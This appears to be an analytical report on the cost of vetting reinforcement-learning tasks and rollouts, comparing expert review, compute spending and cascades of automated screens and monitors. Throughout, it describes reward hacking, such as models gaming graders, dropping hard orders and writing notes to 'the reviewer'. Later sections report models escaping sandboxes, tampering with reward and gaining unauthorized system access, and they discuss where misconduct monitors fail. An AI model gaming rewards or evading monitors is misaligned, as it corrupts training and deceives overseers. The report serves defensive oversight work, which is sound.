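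The remaining method is to read a model's summary and follow its links into the transcript. A 10,000-token summary takes half an hour, so this can save over 90% of the time if few passages need a closer look. Several tools work this way:

- Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses a model to find problems across many transcripts. In one hacking benchmark it noticed that the environment lacked packages that the model was trying to use. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.
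- Transect, which AISI researchers built on Inspect Scout, puts recorded events, token use and model-written labels on one timeline. A reviewer can go from any label to the turns behind it.
- Automated Information Triage (AIT) was the subject of a keynote at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, experts first define success, milestones and review criteria. Scanners and judging models then produce a narrative of the run and a list of key decision points, with links to the source.

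All of these can miss whatever the model leaves out or misdescribes. Transect gave each of the main model's 580 outputs a single activity label, and only two were labelled as forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the main model may have formed few hypotheses, or the labels may have missed some that came up during other work. If a turn mostly fixes a bug but also opens a forbidden file, a timeline could miss the file access in the same way. Five labelling passes by the same model agreed completely on about 82% of outputs, but this doesn't show that the labels are right, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

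Models also misidentify where a rollout went wrong. Liang and colleagues' best system located the decisive error, within a margin their annotators accepted, in 58.7% of cases, even though it was told that every attempt had failed. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and recommend requiring scanners to cite the passage. A reviewer can then reject an invented finding within seconds, but citations don't help the reviewer find passages the scanner missed.

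### What reviewers do with these tools

Several small experiments show that better displays help people answer questions about a rollout. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten questions about excerpts from coding sessions. With a diagram of the run, participants took 44 seconds per question and got 95% right, compared with 100 seconds and 76% with the ordinary log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a better display cut the time per question from 145 seconds to 90 for eight people. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people with a ten-minute limit answered 21 of 25 questions correctly using a visual display and 2 of 25 using a command-line viewer.

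Unlike these participants, who had a question to answer, a reviewer looking for misconduct often doesn't know what to ask. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by asking 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing model had answered a question correctly. One display showed the usual list of steps and screenshots. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the model's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. With the checklist, the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds and accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but these differences are too small to mean much with 12 people.

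The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement didn't come from catching more errors. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers had based the checklist on the model's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement still got a green tick if that reasoning counted it as met. Summaries of training rollouts carry the same risk if they rely on the model's account without checking it. A safer summary would draw on recorded commands and file changes and list the model's claims separately.

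Reviewers who share the same summaries can still reach different conclusions. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students tried to identify the step that caused each of more than 1,000 failures, using model-written summaries to navigate. Pairs of students who examined the same failure chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. No group worked without summaries, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries helped or hurt.

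The published times for reviewing whole rollouts are much shorter than the time needed to read a long one:

| Source | What the reviewer did | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) | Checked for invented information in an industrial workflow, with a model's suspected location marked | 8–12 minutes |
| *Counsel* (2026) | Judged errors that a model had flagged in customer-service tasks | 20 minutes |
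| *Counsel* | Did the same for data-analysis code | 30 minutes |
| *SWE-Cycle* | Checked an automated verdict on a coding task against patches and logs | 60 minutes |
| *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) | Compared two plans for evaluating an agent, with their code and the agent's transcripts | 68 minutes |

At ordinary speed, an expert can read about 9,500 tokens in half an hour. The shorter times are therefore enough for short rollouts or checks of marked passages, but too low to budget for a full reading of 300,000 tokens.

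### One rollout, read in full and by guided search

If the model's final change in the 300,000-token rollout has 200 lines, inspecting it takes an hour at 200 lines an hour. Rerunning the grader and checking two of the model's claims takes another hour. A guided reviewer also reads the task, another model's summary, three widely spaced passages that that model flagged, and 12 turns chosen at random from the rest. The table gives the hours for two versions of the guided search, which differ only in how much text the reviewer reads around each flagged turn. The hourly rate is the $90 used for vetting coding tasks.

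| | Read in full | Guided, five turns either side | Guided, one turn either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout | 15.8 | – | – |
| Task and summary (10,000 tokens) | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three flagged passages | – | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Twelve random turns | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Final change | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rerunning and checking claims | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total hours | 17.8 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Cost | $1,600 | $650 | $430 |

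Reading the rollout costs far more than generating it. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues used, generating 300,000 tokens costs $4.50. Cheaper readers could do some of the work. *TRACER* (2026) paid trained annotators 50 RMB (about $7) an hour. At that rate, the 15.8 hours of plain reading would cost about $110. Those annotators had general data-labelling experience, so they might spot an odd command but would probably not recognise a subtly wrong fix.

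Guided search is also more likely than a full reading to miss misconduct. With five turns either side of each flagged passage, the reviewer reads 90,000 of the 300,000 tokens. If the misconduct occupies a single turn outside the flagged passages, the 12 random turns have about a 10% chance of including it. Suppose the flags lead to the misconduct 59% of the time, the rate at which Liang and colleagues' best system found the decisive error. The reviewer would then read the misconduct in about 63% of such rollouts. A full reading always includes it, though the reader may still fail to recognise it.

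A reviewer guided by flags can get through 2.4 rollouts in the time it takes to read one in full. If each rollout contained one turn with misconduct, the guided reviewer would come across 1.5 of those turns, compared with one from a full reading. Full reading is the better use of the hours only if the flags lead to the misconduct less than about a third of the time. That is unlikely for crude cheating such as editing the tests, but quite possible when a model has disguised what it did.

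## The total bill for a frontier training run

Having experts vet every task in a 50,000-task run would cost about $15 million, one-eighth of what the computing time for those tasks might cost. Reading every rollout from the same run would take them about 420 million hours, more than any developer could buy. Both figures depend on the size of the run, and most public information about run sizes comes from the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

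### How many tasks and rollouts a run contains

Published task counts range from about ten thousand to more than two million, partly because developers count different things. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai built over 10,000 coding environments from thousands of repositories. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 320,000 tasks, of which 120,000 involve coding, 150,000 web search and 50,000 other tools. Zarov and colleagues' 2.2 million is the largest of these counts.

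A developer may build many more tasks than it trains on. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for producing millions of coding tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team applied the method to its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its training experiments, the team first let the untrained model try the tasks and dropped those that were too easy or too hard. Experts would need to vet only the tasks that pass this kind of filter.

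The number of attempts per task also varies. Small runs often use 8 or 16. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 64 in its coding runs, with 16 tasks in each training step. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a task to produce at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which suggests that buyers commonly use groups of that size.

The number of rollouts is training steps times tasks per step times attempts per task. *ToolAnchor* (2026), a tool-use experiment on just eight GPUs, lists settings of 3,000 steps, 32 tasks and 16 attempts. If the run completed every step, it produced about 1.5 million rollouts.

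The best public clue to how many rollouts it takes to train a model near the frontier is the number of sandboxes, the isolated copies of an environment in which rollouts run. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, citing the technical report by K3's developer, Moonshot AI, reports that training and evaluation created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, or saved templates, which is about 34 sandboxes per image. This suggests that a large run has tens of millions of rollouts, although the number of sandboxes isn't the number of training rollouts. It includes sandboxes used for evaluation, and the system can copy a finished sandbox for grading, while a mathematics problem may need no sandbox at all.

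DeepSeek's reports describe how many sandboxes run at once. That number grew from hundreds of thousands in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to millions in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

A frontier training run may also include several reinforcement learning runs. Moonshot trained nine models by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. DeepSeek did the same with more than ten specialist models for V4. If the three K3 coding models shared their tasks, each task was used to train three models before release, and developers can use it again for the next model.

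OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish task counts, attempts per task or training steps for their flagship models. Anthropic has disclosed what share of its environments it flagged for problems in 2026, but not how many it has. The closest thing to a figure comes from Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells training tasks. He said in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from his company.

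### What tasks and computing time cost

Foody gives prices from $50 to $10,000 per task, with $2,000 as his example for legal work. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a narrower range of $200 to $2,000. Foody says a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

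At $2,000 each, 50,000 tasks a month would cost $1.2 billion a year. Anthropic had discussed spending a similar amount, over $1 billion, on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. They also give a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so a billion dollars of tasks is a small part of a leading developer's costs.

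Some developers avoid these prices by having models build the tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) calls building the necessary environments by hand "impractical". In DeepSeek's coding pipeline, one agent designs a task and another builds it. Several more agents attempt it, then an inspector looks for faults and a repair agent fixes them. Reviewing such a task at $300 would probably cost more than making it.

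The usual reference for computing costs is the August 2025 estimate by Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize. They assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task. They also assume a developer uses each task in five research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400 per task.

Mechanize sells environments, and its essay argues that buyers should spend more per task because computing time is so expensive. A high estimate therefore helps its business, but the inputs are public and can be checked:

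- **The token price still looks reasonable.** Erdil and colleagues used the price of xAI's Grok 4. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists the same $15 for Kimi K3's output, and $3 for its input. A developer's own chips cost it less than its prices to customers. Erdil and colleagues reply that the developer could have sold that capacity, so the customer price is the real cost of using it.
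- **They charge the output price for every token**, although a model reads much of a transcript instead of writing it. In Liang and colleagues' web-search rollouts, tools returned about three-quarters of the text. At K3's two prices, that mix would bring the $2,400 down to about $950. Resending earlier text at each step and computing the updates to the model would add some of that back.
- **500,000 tokens is a forecast**, and most published averages for 2026 are far lower.

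According to newer figures from Foody, Mercor used about $500,000 of computing time to train Z.ai's GLM-4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks. That is roughly $280 per task for one run, a little over half of Mechanize's $480. Foody also sells environments and didn't give the number of attempts, but an actual bill is better evidence than a forecast, so $2,400 over an average task's lifetime is more likely to be too high than too low.

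### One run, fully costed

Our example run has 50,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each, five uses of every task and 500,000 tokens per rollout. We assume that vetting a task takes three expert hours at $100 an hour.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 50,000 × 64 × 5 | 16 million |
| Tokens | 16 million × 500,000 | 8 trillion |
| Computing cost | 8 trillion × $15 per million | $120 million |
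| Hours to vet every task once | 50,000 × 3 | 150,000 |
| Cost of vetting | 150,000 × $100 | $15 million |
| Hours to read every rollout | 8 trillion × 0.75 / (238 × 60) | 420 million |
| Cost of reading | 420 million × $100 | $42 billion |

The example run is large but not excessive. If each task is used once, the run has 3.2 million rollouts, or 3,125 steps of the size in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. With all five uses, the total is about a third of the number of sandboxes Kimi K3 had.

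Vetting adds 12.5% to the computing cost. If the tasks cost $2,000 each, it adds 15% to the $100 million purchase. Repair and rechecking add another $5 million if half of the tasks need two hours each, as in the earlier estimate for simple coding tasks. A developer that can pay for the training can also pay for the vetting and repairs.

Reading every rollout would occupy 210,000 people for a year, at 2,000 hours each, and cost more than twice OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026. Guided search of 16 million rollouts would still take 75 million hours and cost $7.5 billion, even at 4.7 hours each, the faster of the two estimates for a 300,000-token rollout.

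Reading even one rollout per task in full is too expensive for most purposes. It would take 1.3 million hours and cost $131 million, more than all the computing time, and would cover only one rollout in 320. The $15 million it costs to vet every task would pay for about 5,700 full readings, or one rollout in 2,800.

The same limit applies to Mercor's own quality control. Foody said that the company generates ten rollouts per task and uses automated systems and human reviewers to check the scores. If each rollout had 500,000 tokens, reading all ten in full would take 263 hours and cost $26,300, for a task that sells for perhaps $2,000. The reviewers must be reading only selected parts, or the rollouts must be much shorter.

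### Which inputs change the conclusion

The number of tasks doesn't affect the comparison between vetting and computing, because both costs grow with it. For each task, the ratio is

(hours × hourly rate) / (attempts × uses × tokens per rollout × price per token)

In the example run this is $300 / $2,400. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example run | Vetting hours | Vetting cost | Computing cost | Hours to read every rollout |
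|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | $15 million | $120 million | 420 million |
| 320,000 tasks | 960,000 | $96 million | $768 million | 2.7 billion |
| 2.2 million tasks | 6.6 million | $660 million | $5.3 billion | 18.5 billion |
| 16 attempts per task | 150,000 | $15 million | $30 million | 105 million |
| One use per task | 150,000 | $15 million | $24 million | 84 million |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | 150,000 | $15 million | $24 million | 84 million |
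| $5 per million tokens | 150,000 | $15 million | $40 million | 420 million |
| 27 hours to vet a task | 1.35 million | $135 million | $120 million | 420 million |
| $200 an hour | 150,000 | $30 million | $120 million | 420 million |

The total depends most on the hours of vetting per task, which is also the weakest assumption in the example. The example uses three hours, near the bottom of the range for a simple coding task, but rollouts of 500,000 tokens suggest hard tasks, which take 15 to 39 hours to vet. Some of the tasks that Mercor sells would take a person a month to complete. Vetting costs as much as computing at 24 hours per task. At 27 hours, the middle of the range for hard coding tasks, it costs $135 million, which is more than computing. A developer with a billion-dollar budget for environments could still pay that, but it would have to treat vetting as one of the main costs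 of the run.

Vetting millions of tasks costs no more relative to the computing in the table, but a real collection that large probably consists mostly of small, cheap tasks with short rollouts. Its developer would then spend far less than $5.3 billion on computing and have little reason to spend $660 million on vetting.

The low values can also occur together. With 16 attempts, one use, 100,000 tokens per rollout and $5 per million tokens, compute costs only $400,000, while vetting still costs $15 million. Reading every rollout would then take 4.2 million hours, a hundredth of the original figure but still 28 times the vetting hours.

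No plausible change would make it affordable for experts to read every rollout in full, because the costs of reading and generating both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. If an expert charges $100 an hour and generation costs $15 per million tokens, reading costs 350 times as much as generating, whatever the number or length of the rollouts, and the expert's rate would have to fall to 29 cents an hour for the two costs to be equal.

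Computing cost is a convenient measure, but it leaves out the harm that bad tasks can do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes training a model on 80 of the company's own environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. A normal run would mix such environments with many sound ones, so the effect should be weaker. Still, a developer that wants to avoid such a result may reasonably spend more on vetting than the computing cost alone would justify.

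### Whether there are enough experts

Foody said that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. The example run's 150,000 hours are 6% of that, or the work of about 290 full-time people for a quarter. At that rate, Mercor's experts would need 42 years to read every rollout.

Hard tasks take much more of the available expert time. At 27 hours each, 50,000 of them would use 54% of Mercor's expert hours for a quarter, and the same number of research tasks, at 47 hours each, would use 94%. Mercor's experts include lawyers, doctors and bankers as well as software engineers, so only some of them could vet a coding task. Most are also busy building tasks. If a task takes ten hours to make, three hours of vetting raises the demand for expert labor by 30%.

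Other companies, such as Surge and Handshake, have their own experts, and one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard". Managing them and controlling the quality of their work is harder. A researcher asked how a developer could be sure that contractors weren't "just using LLMs". This would be especially damaging in a review. If reviewers paste the task into a model and copy its verdict, the developer pays an expert's price for an automated check, and the reviewers may all miss the same faults.

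### What waiting costs

A hundred full-time reviewers would need about 37 weeks to vet the example run's 50,000 tasks, and a thousand would need just under four. Training can start on the tasks that have passed while reviewers check the rest. If the run uses the tasks at an even rate over 12 weeks, about 310 reviewers can keep pace.

A steady stream of new tasks is harder to manage. If 50,000 tasks arrive each month, vetting them takes about 940 reviewers working 160 hours a month each. A team of 500 would clear 26,700 and fall behind by 23,300 every month. After half a year, it would have a backlog of 140,000 tasks.

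Anthropic had this problem in 2026. An automated review covered all its environments, but people had to decide what to do with the ones it flagged. By spring the company was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after repair. In the example run, 10% would be 5,000 tasks.

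A second pause followed in the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic stopped training pre-release models on higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. By August 31, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

The cost of such a delay depends on what the chips do in the meantime. OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research computing comes to $52 million a day. If a paused run uses a tenth of that capacity and nothing else can use it, three idle days cost about $15.6 million, slightly more than vetting the entire example run. On those assumptions, paying reviewers double is worthwhile if it shortens the pause by more than three days. In practice, the developer can usually give the chips other work, so the main effect of the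 delay is a later release.

Skipping the review can also waste training time. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments before resuming training.

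## Building the cascade: which checks, in what order, and how many flags

In the 50,000-task example, running every task and having a language model read each one would cost about $35,000, compared with $15 million for expert vetting. These cheap checks can't replace the experts, but they can be used to select which tasks the experts read. A cascade is a series of checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which the result of each check determines which tasks go on to the next. Whether a cascade saves money depends on how many tasks it flags. A screen that wrongly flags 5% of good tasks would still send the experts about 2,500 of them, which would take 7,500 hours to review.

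### Seven stages and what they cost

| Stage | What it catches | Cost per item | Cost for 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | Fixes left in the history, open network access, dependencies without fixed versions | Under $0.01 | Under $500 |
| Running the reference and empty solutions | Broken tasks, graders that reward doing nothing | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Reward statistics across attempts | Impossible tasks, rare or oddly quick passes | Nothing if the rollouts exist, $12 for eight new ones | $0–$600,000 |
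| A model reading the task | Mismatches between instruction, tests and reference | $0.60 | $30,000 |
| A model reading one rollout | Cheating that shows in the transcript | $0.50–$2.50 | $25,000–$125,000 |
| An agent attacking the task from inside | Tests that accept wrong work | $0.30–$22.50 | $15,000–$1.1 million |
| An expert | Faults that nobody wrote a check for | $300 | $15 million |

The prices of the first two stages are estimates for ordinary coding tasks. A research task whose reference solution trains a model costs far more to run. Eight new rollouts of 100,000 tokens each cost $12 at the earlier price of $15 per million tokens.

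For the check in which a model reads the task, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports average costs of 40 to 80 cents per task for audits by Claude Opus 4.7 on six benchmarks. At that model's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading a 100,000-token rollout costs 50 cents and reading a 500,000-token one costs $2.50, plus a few cents for the written verdict. Reading one rollout per task is therefore cheap, but reading all 16 million in the example run at $2.50 each would cost $40 million, a third of the computing bill.

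**Static rules** work best on tricks already described. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), a small model matched customer orders to delivery records. The visible score was the share of in-scope orders the model had marked complete, so it could cheat by dropping difficult orders from the scope or by marking orders complete without evidence. Two rules, one for each trick, caught all 14 attempts in 60 runs and flagged one of 35 honest failures. But the labels used the same definitions of the tricks as the rules, so the result mostly confirms that the rules find what they describe. Neither rule covers a third trick, adding easy, irrelevant orders to raise the share completed.

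**Running solutions** shows whether a task works at all. Among the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found one whose reference fix failed in his test system. Testing graders on deliberately corrupted answers is a cheap addition that needs no language model. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks with noise, rescaling or missing values, and ran the 780 results through the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum were missing. A more expensive check missed these faults, as a coding agent instructed to cheat finished attempts on four of the five tasks and earned nothing.

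**Reward statistics** take no extra work to collect, because the training software already records every score. A pass rate of zero is one warning sign, as Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym showed. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking for successes that took suspiciously few steps and for models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) applies an expensive check to passing rollouts, starting with those from the groups with the fewest passes. If one rollout of eight passes, its reward is 0.875 above the group's average, but if seven pass, each is only 0.125 above it. Exposing the lone pass as a hack corrects seven times as much of the training signal as exposing one of the seven. In two test beds for reward hacking, this method brought hacking close to zero, while random audits with the same budget and penalty did not. The method is meant to protect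 the training update, so reviewers who want to find faulty tasks should also check any task that suddenly goes from no passes to all passes, since the model may have found a trick that works every time.

**A model can look for contradictions** between the parts of a task. BenchGuard, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings to compare, and experts then judge the findings. There can be a lot of findings to judge. Rajan cites an auditor called ABA that flags over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. At that rate, it would flag more than 12,500 of the example's 50,000 tasks.

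A model's opinion is also a poor substitute for a test that can be run. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would block known exploits. He was able to check 61 of its "yes" answers by running the tests, and 30 were wrong.

**An agent inside the environment** can try to earn the reward by cheating. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models attack 1,860 command-line tasks without access to the grader's code. They cheated successfully on 409 tasks (22%). A judging model discarded the passing attempts that had solved the task honestly, about a quarter of the total. The researchers then checked 49 of the hackable environments by hand and found no false positives.

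Rajan used a cheaper method, in which a model proposes wrong patches without exploring the container and a script runs them. Three rounds and the follow-up checks cost $14 for 49 tasks, or about 30 cents each. The $22.50 in the table would pay for three full attempts of 500,000 tokens. With either method, somebody has to confirm that each passing patch is wrong. When Rajan hid the reference fix from the attacking model, 31% of its passing patches were that fix.

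**The expert** comes last and can start from the evidence that earlier stages collected. Expert review can be quick. Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours cleaning up SWE-Bench Pro V2 and fixed or withdrew 480 of its 731 tasks, which is about 50 minutes per changed task. He then attacked 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark and found a working hack in 23, so expert review doesn't replace the attack stage.

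### Which check goes first

Suppose any task that fails a check goes back to its supplier, and only tasks that pass every check reach an expert. The order of the checks then doesn't affect which tasks the expert reads. It affects only the cost, because a task that fails early skips the later checks.

Let check A cost *a* and remove a share *u* of tasks, while check B costs *b* and removes a share *v*. Starting with A costs *a* + (1 − *u*)*b* per task, and starting with B costs *b* + (1 − *v*)*a*. A should go first if

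*a* / *u* < *b* / *v*

The same comparison works for any two adjacent checks in a longer series, so the cheapest order runs the checks by increasing ratio of cost to chance of removal.

The example below uses three of the checks. The 25% and 22% are rounded from the figures for ABA and the command-line tasks, while the 5% and the $10 are assumptions.

| Check | Cost per task | Share removed | Cost divided by share |
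|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference and empty solutions | $0.10 | 5% | $2.00 |
| A model reads the task | $0.60 | 25% | $2.40 |
| An agent attacks the task | $10.00 | 22% | $45.45 |

In this order, the average cost per task is

$0.10 + 0.95 × $0.60 + 0.95 × 0.75 × $10 = $7.80

or $390,000 for 50,000 tasks. The reverse order costs $10.53 per task, or $526,000. Both leave about 27,800 tasks for the experts.

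The cheapest check doesn't always go first. If the model removed 40% of tasks, its ratio would fall to $1.50 and it should go ahead of the test runs, even though it costs six times as much. But this reordering would save only about a cent per task. In practice, it matters more to avoid running expensive checks on tasks that a cheap one would have removed.

The ratio also shows whether a check is worth having, because it is the cost of removing one task, and each removed task saves a $300 expert review. The agent costs $45 per task removed, well below the $300 saved.

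All of this assumes that the checks are independent, so that each removes the same share of tasks whatever the earlier ones have removed. Real checks overlap, however. Of every 100 tasks, the agent alone would remove 22, but the model that reads the task might already have removed 15 of these for weak tests. The agent would then remove only 7 of the remaining 75 tasks, and its ratio would rise from $45 to $107. If it removed only 2% of the remaining tasks, the ratio would be $500, and sending those tasks straight to an expert would be cheaper.

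A developer can measure the overlap by running every check on the same few hundred tasks. The developer then puts the check with the lowest ratio first, recalculates the other checks' ratios on the tasks that remain, and repeats.

The rule also treats every removal as correct, but wrongly rejecting a $2,000 task wastes far more money than running the checks in a bad order. A check that is almost never wrong, such as whether the reference solution passes the task's own tests, can reject tasks automatically, but a noisier check should only flag them for a person to read.

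### Combining the flags of two screens

The share of tasks that a screen flags is

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

where *p* is the prevalence of bad tasks, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. Suppose 10 of the 50,000 tasks are bad, and a screen has a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags about 2,508 tasks, of which 8 or 9 are bad.

With a second, independent screen of the same quality, the developer can send experts every task that either screen flags, or only those that both flag. If either flag is enough, a bad task gets through only when both screens miss it, which happens 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). Sensitivity rises to 97.75%, but the false positive rate rises to 9.75% because a good task has two chances to be wrongly flagged. If both screens must flag a task, sensitivity falls to 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85) and the false positive rate falls to 0.25%.

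| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Tasks flagged | Bad tasks among them | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 85% | 5% | 2,508 | 8.5 | 7,500 |
| Either flags | 97.75% | 9.75% | 4,884 | 9.8 | 14,700 |
| Both must flag | 72.25% | 0.25% | 132 | 7.2 | 400 |

Requiring both flags gives up about one bad task in ten and cuts expert hours by 95%. The second screen also costs less, because it checks only the 2,508 tasks that the first one flagged. At $10 per task, an attack by an agent would cost about $25,000 instead of $500,000.

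Anthropic has used a two-stage filter of this kind to monitor its internal use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the results from the company's August 2026 report. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, and people then read about 50 records a week. This stage was much stricter than a screen with a 5% false positive rate, which would cut false positives only 20-fold. The trade-off was that in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

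Two models that read the same text will probably make some of the same mistakes. If the screens' results have a correlation of 0.3, both among good tasks and among bad ones, the two-flag rule sends experts about 845 tasks instead of 132, and the either-flag rule catches 94% of bad tasks instead of 97.75%. If the screens always agree, the second one adds nothing under either rule. It helps to pair screens that use different evidence, such as one that runs the task and another that reads it.

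Requiring two flags makes sense only when both screens look for the same fault; otherwise, a flag from either one has to be enough. A failed reference solution shows that a task is broken, but not whether its instruction is poisoned. Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks had unchanged graders, so a rule that also required a grader fault would have missed all of them.

### Setting the threshold from the budget

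Many screens give each item a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. The expert budget can determine this threshold. At three hours per task, 1,500 hours allow 500 reviews, or 1% of the example's 50,000 tasks. When bad tasks are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so *q* is almost equal to *f* and the screen has to run at a false positive rate of about 1%. The developer can set the threshold without knowing which tasks are bad, by scoring all 50,000 and sending the experts the 500 with the highest scores, minus any reviews reserved for unflagged tasks.

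A stricter threshold lowers sensitivity, sometimes by a lot. In Kezendirane's experiment, a small monitoring model with one prompt caught 13 of 14 cheating attempts but flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Changing the prompt mostly swapped one kind of error for the other. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made fewer errors in total on the same inputs, catching nine attempts and flagging one honest failure.

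Small tests like this can't set a threshold for a large collection. Kezendirane gives a 95% interval of 1% to 15% for one false alarm in 35, which could mean 500 to 7,500 false alarms among 50,000 good items. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends checking a subset of a screen's results against ground truth, and using several annotators if the judgement is subjective.

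If faults are more common, say in 10% of the 50,000 tasks, the same screen, which catches 85% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, flags 6,500 tasks, of which 4,250 are bad. The developer then has little trouble finding faulty tasks and needs most of its budget to repair them.

There are so many rollouts that even a good screen flags too many to review. At a 5% false positive rate, the example run's 16 million rollouts would produce about 800,000 false alarms. At 4.7 hours each, guided searches of these would take almost 3.8 million hours. Requiring two independent flags would reduce this to 40,000 false alarms and 188,000 hours, which is still more time than vetting every task would take.

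Counting flags per task is more practical. Each task in the example has 320 rollouts over its lifetime, so a sound task gets about 16 false flags. If the model cheats in a fifth of the rollouts, the task gets about 67 flags. An expert can read two or three rollouts from each of the tasks with the most flags. This works less well if something harmless about a task, such as an unusual tool, triggers the screen every time. It fails for a hack that occurs in only one of the 320 rollouts.

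### How well the screens perform

METR built the MALT dataset to test how well models detect misconduct in transcripts. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found unwanted behaviour in 1,676. On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors caught 80 to 90% of the bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%, so the 85% in the calculations above is realistic for this kind of test.

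Real training runs are probably harder to monitor than these transcripts. METR produced 1,505 of the bad transcripts by prompting models to misbehave, and warns that these are often obvious. Only 103 transcripts show models reward hacking unprompted. Kezendirane cites research in which monitors trained on prompted hacks often failed to recognise hacks that arose during reinforcement learning. The mix of good and bad runs is also unlike that of a real collection. Bad runs make up 62% of the reviewed transcripts, so if a monitor caught 85% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones, about 97% of its flags would be correct. With 10 bad tasks in 50,000, about 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

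METR presumes that the other 8,229 transcripts are benign, but estimates that 6% of these labels, about 494, are wrong. These errors would distort a measured false positive rate. A monitor that caught 85% of the 494 mislabeled transcripts and never flagged a truly benign one would still appear to have a false positive rate of 5.1%, because the 420 transcripts it caught would be labeled benign. METR avoided this problem by reporting its monitoring results only on the reviewed transcripts.

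*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result. A model read 40 transcripts, with their task descriptions and outcomes, and judged which ones contained reward hacking. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs, which is worse than guessing. The model had no record of events outside the agent's transcript and no information about how the reward came about. With only 40 transcripts the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap from MALT is too large to be due to chance. A screen's performance evidently depends heavily on the cases and the evidence it gets.

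More evidence doesn't always help, though. Kezendirane gave the monitors the full log of actions, then added a list of what each action had changed. With the list, the small model falsely flagged 20 of 35 honest failures under one prompt, up from 10, and Gemini's catches fell from 11 of 14 to 9 under another. A developer should test each addition to a screen's input.

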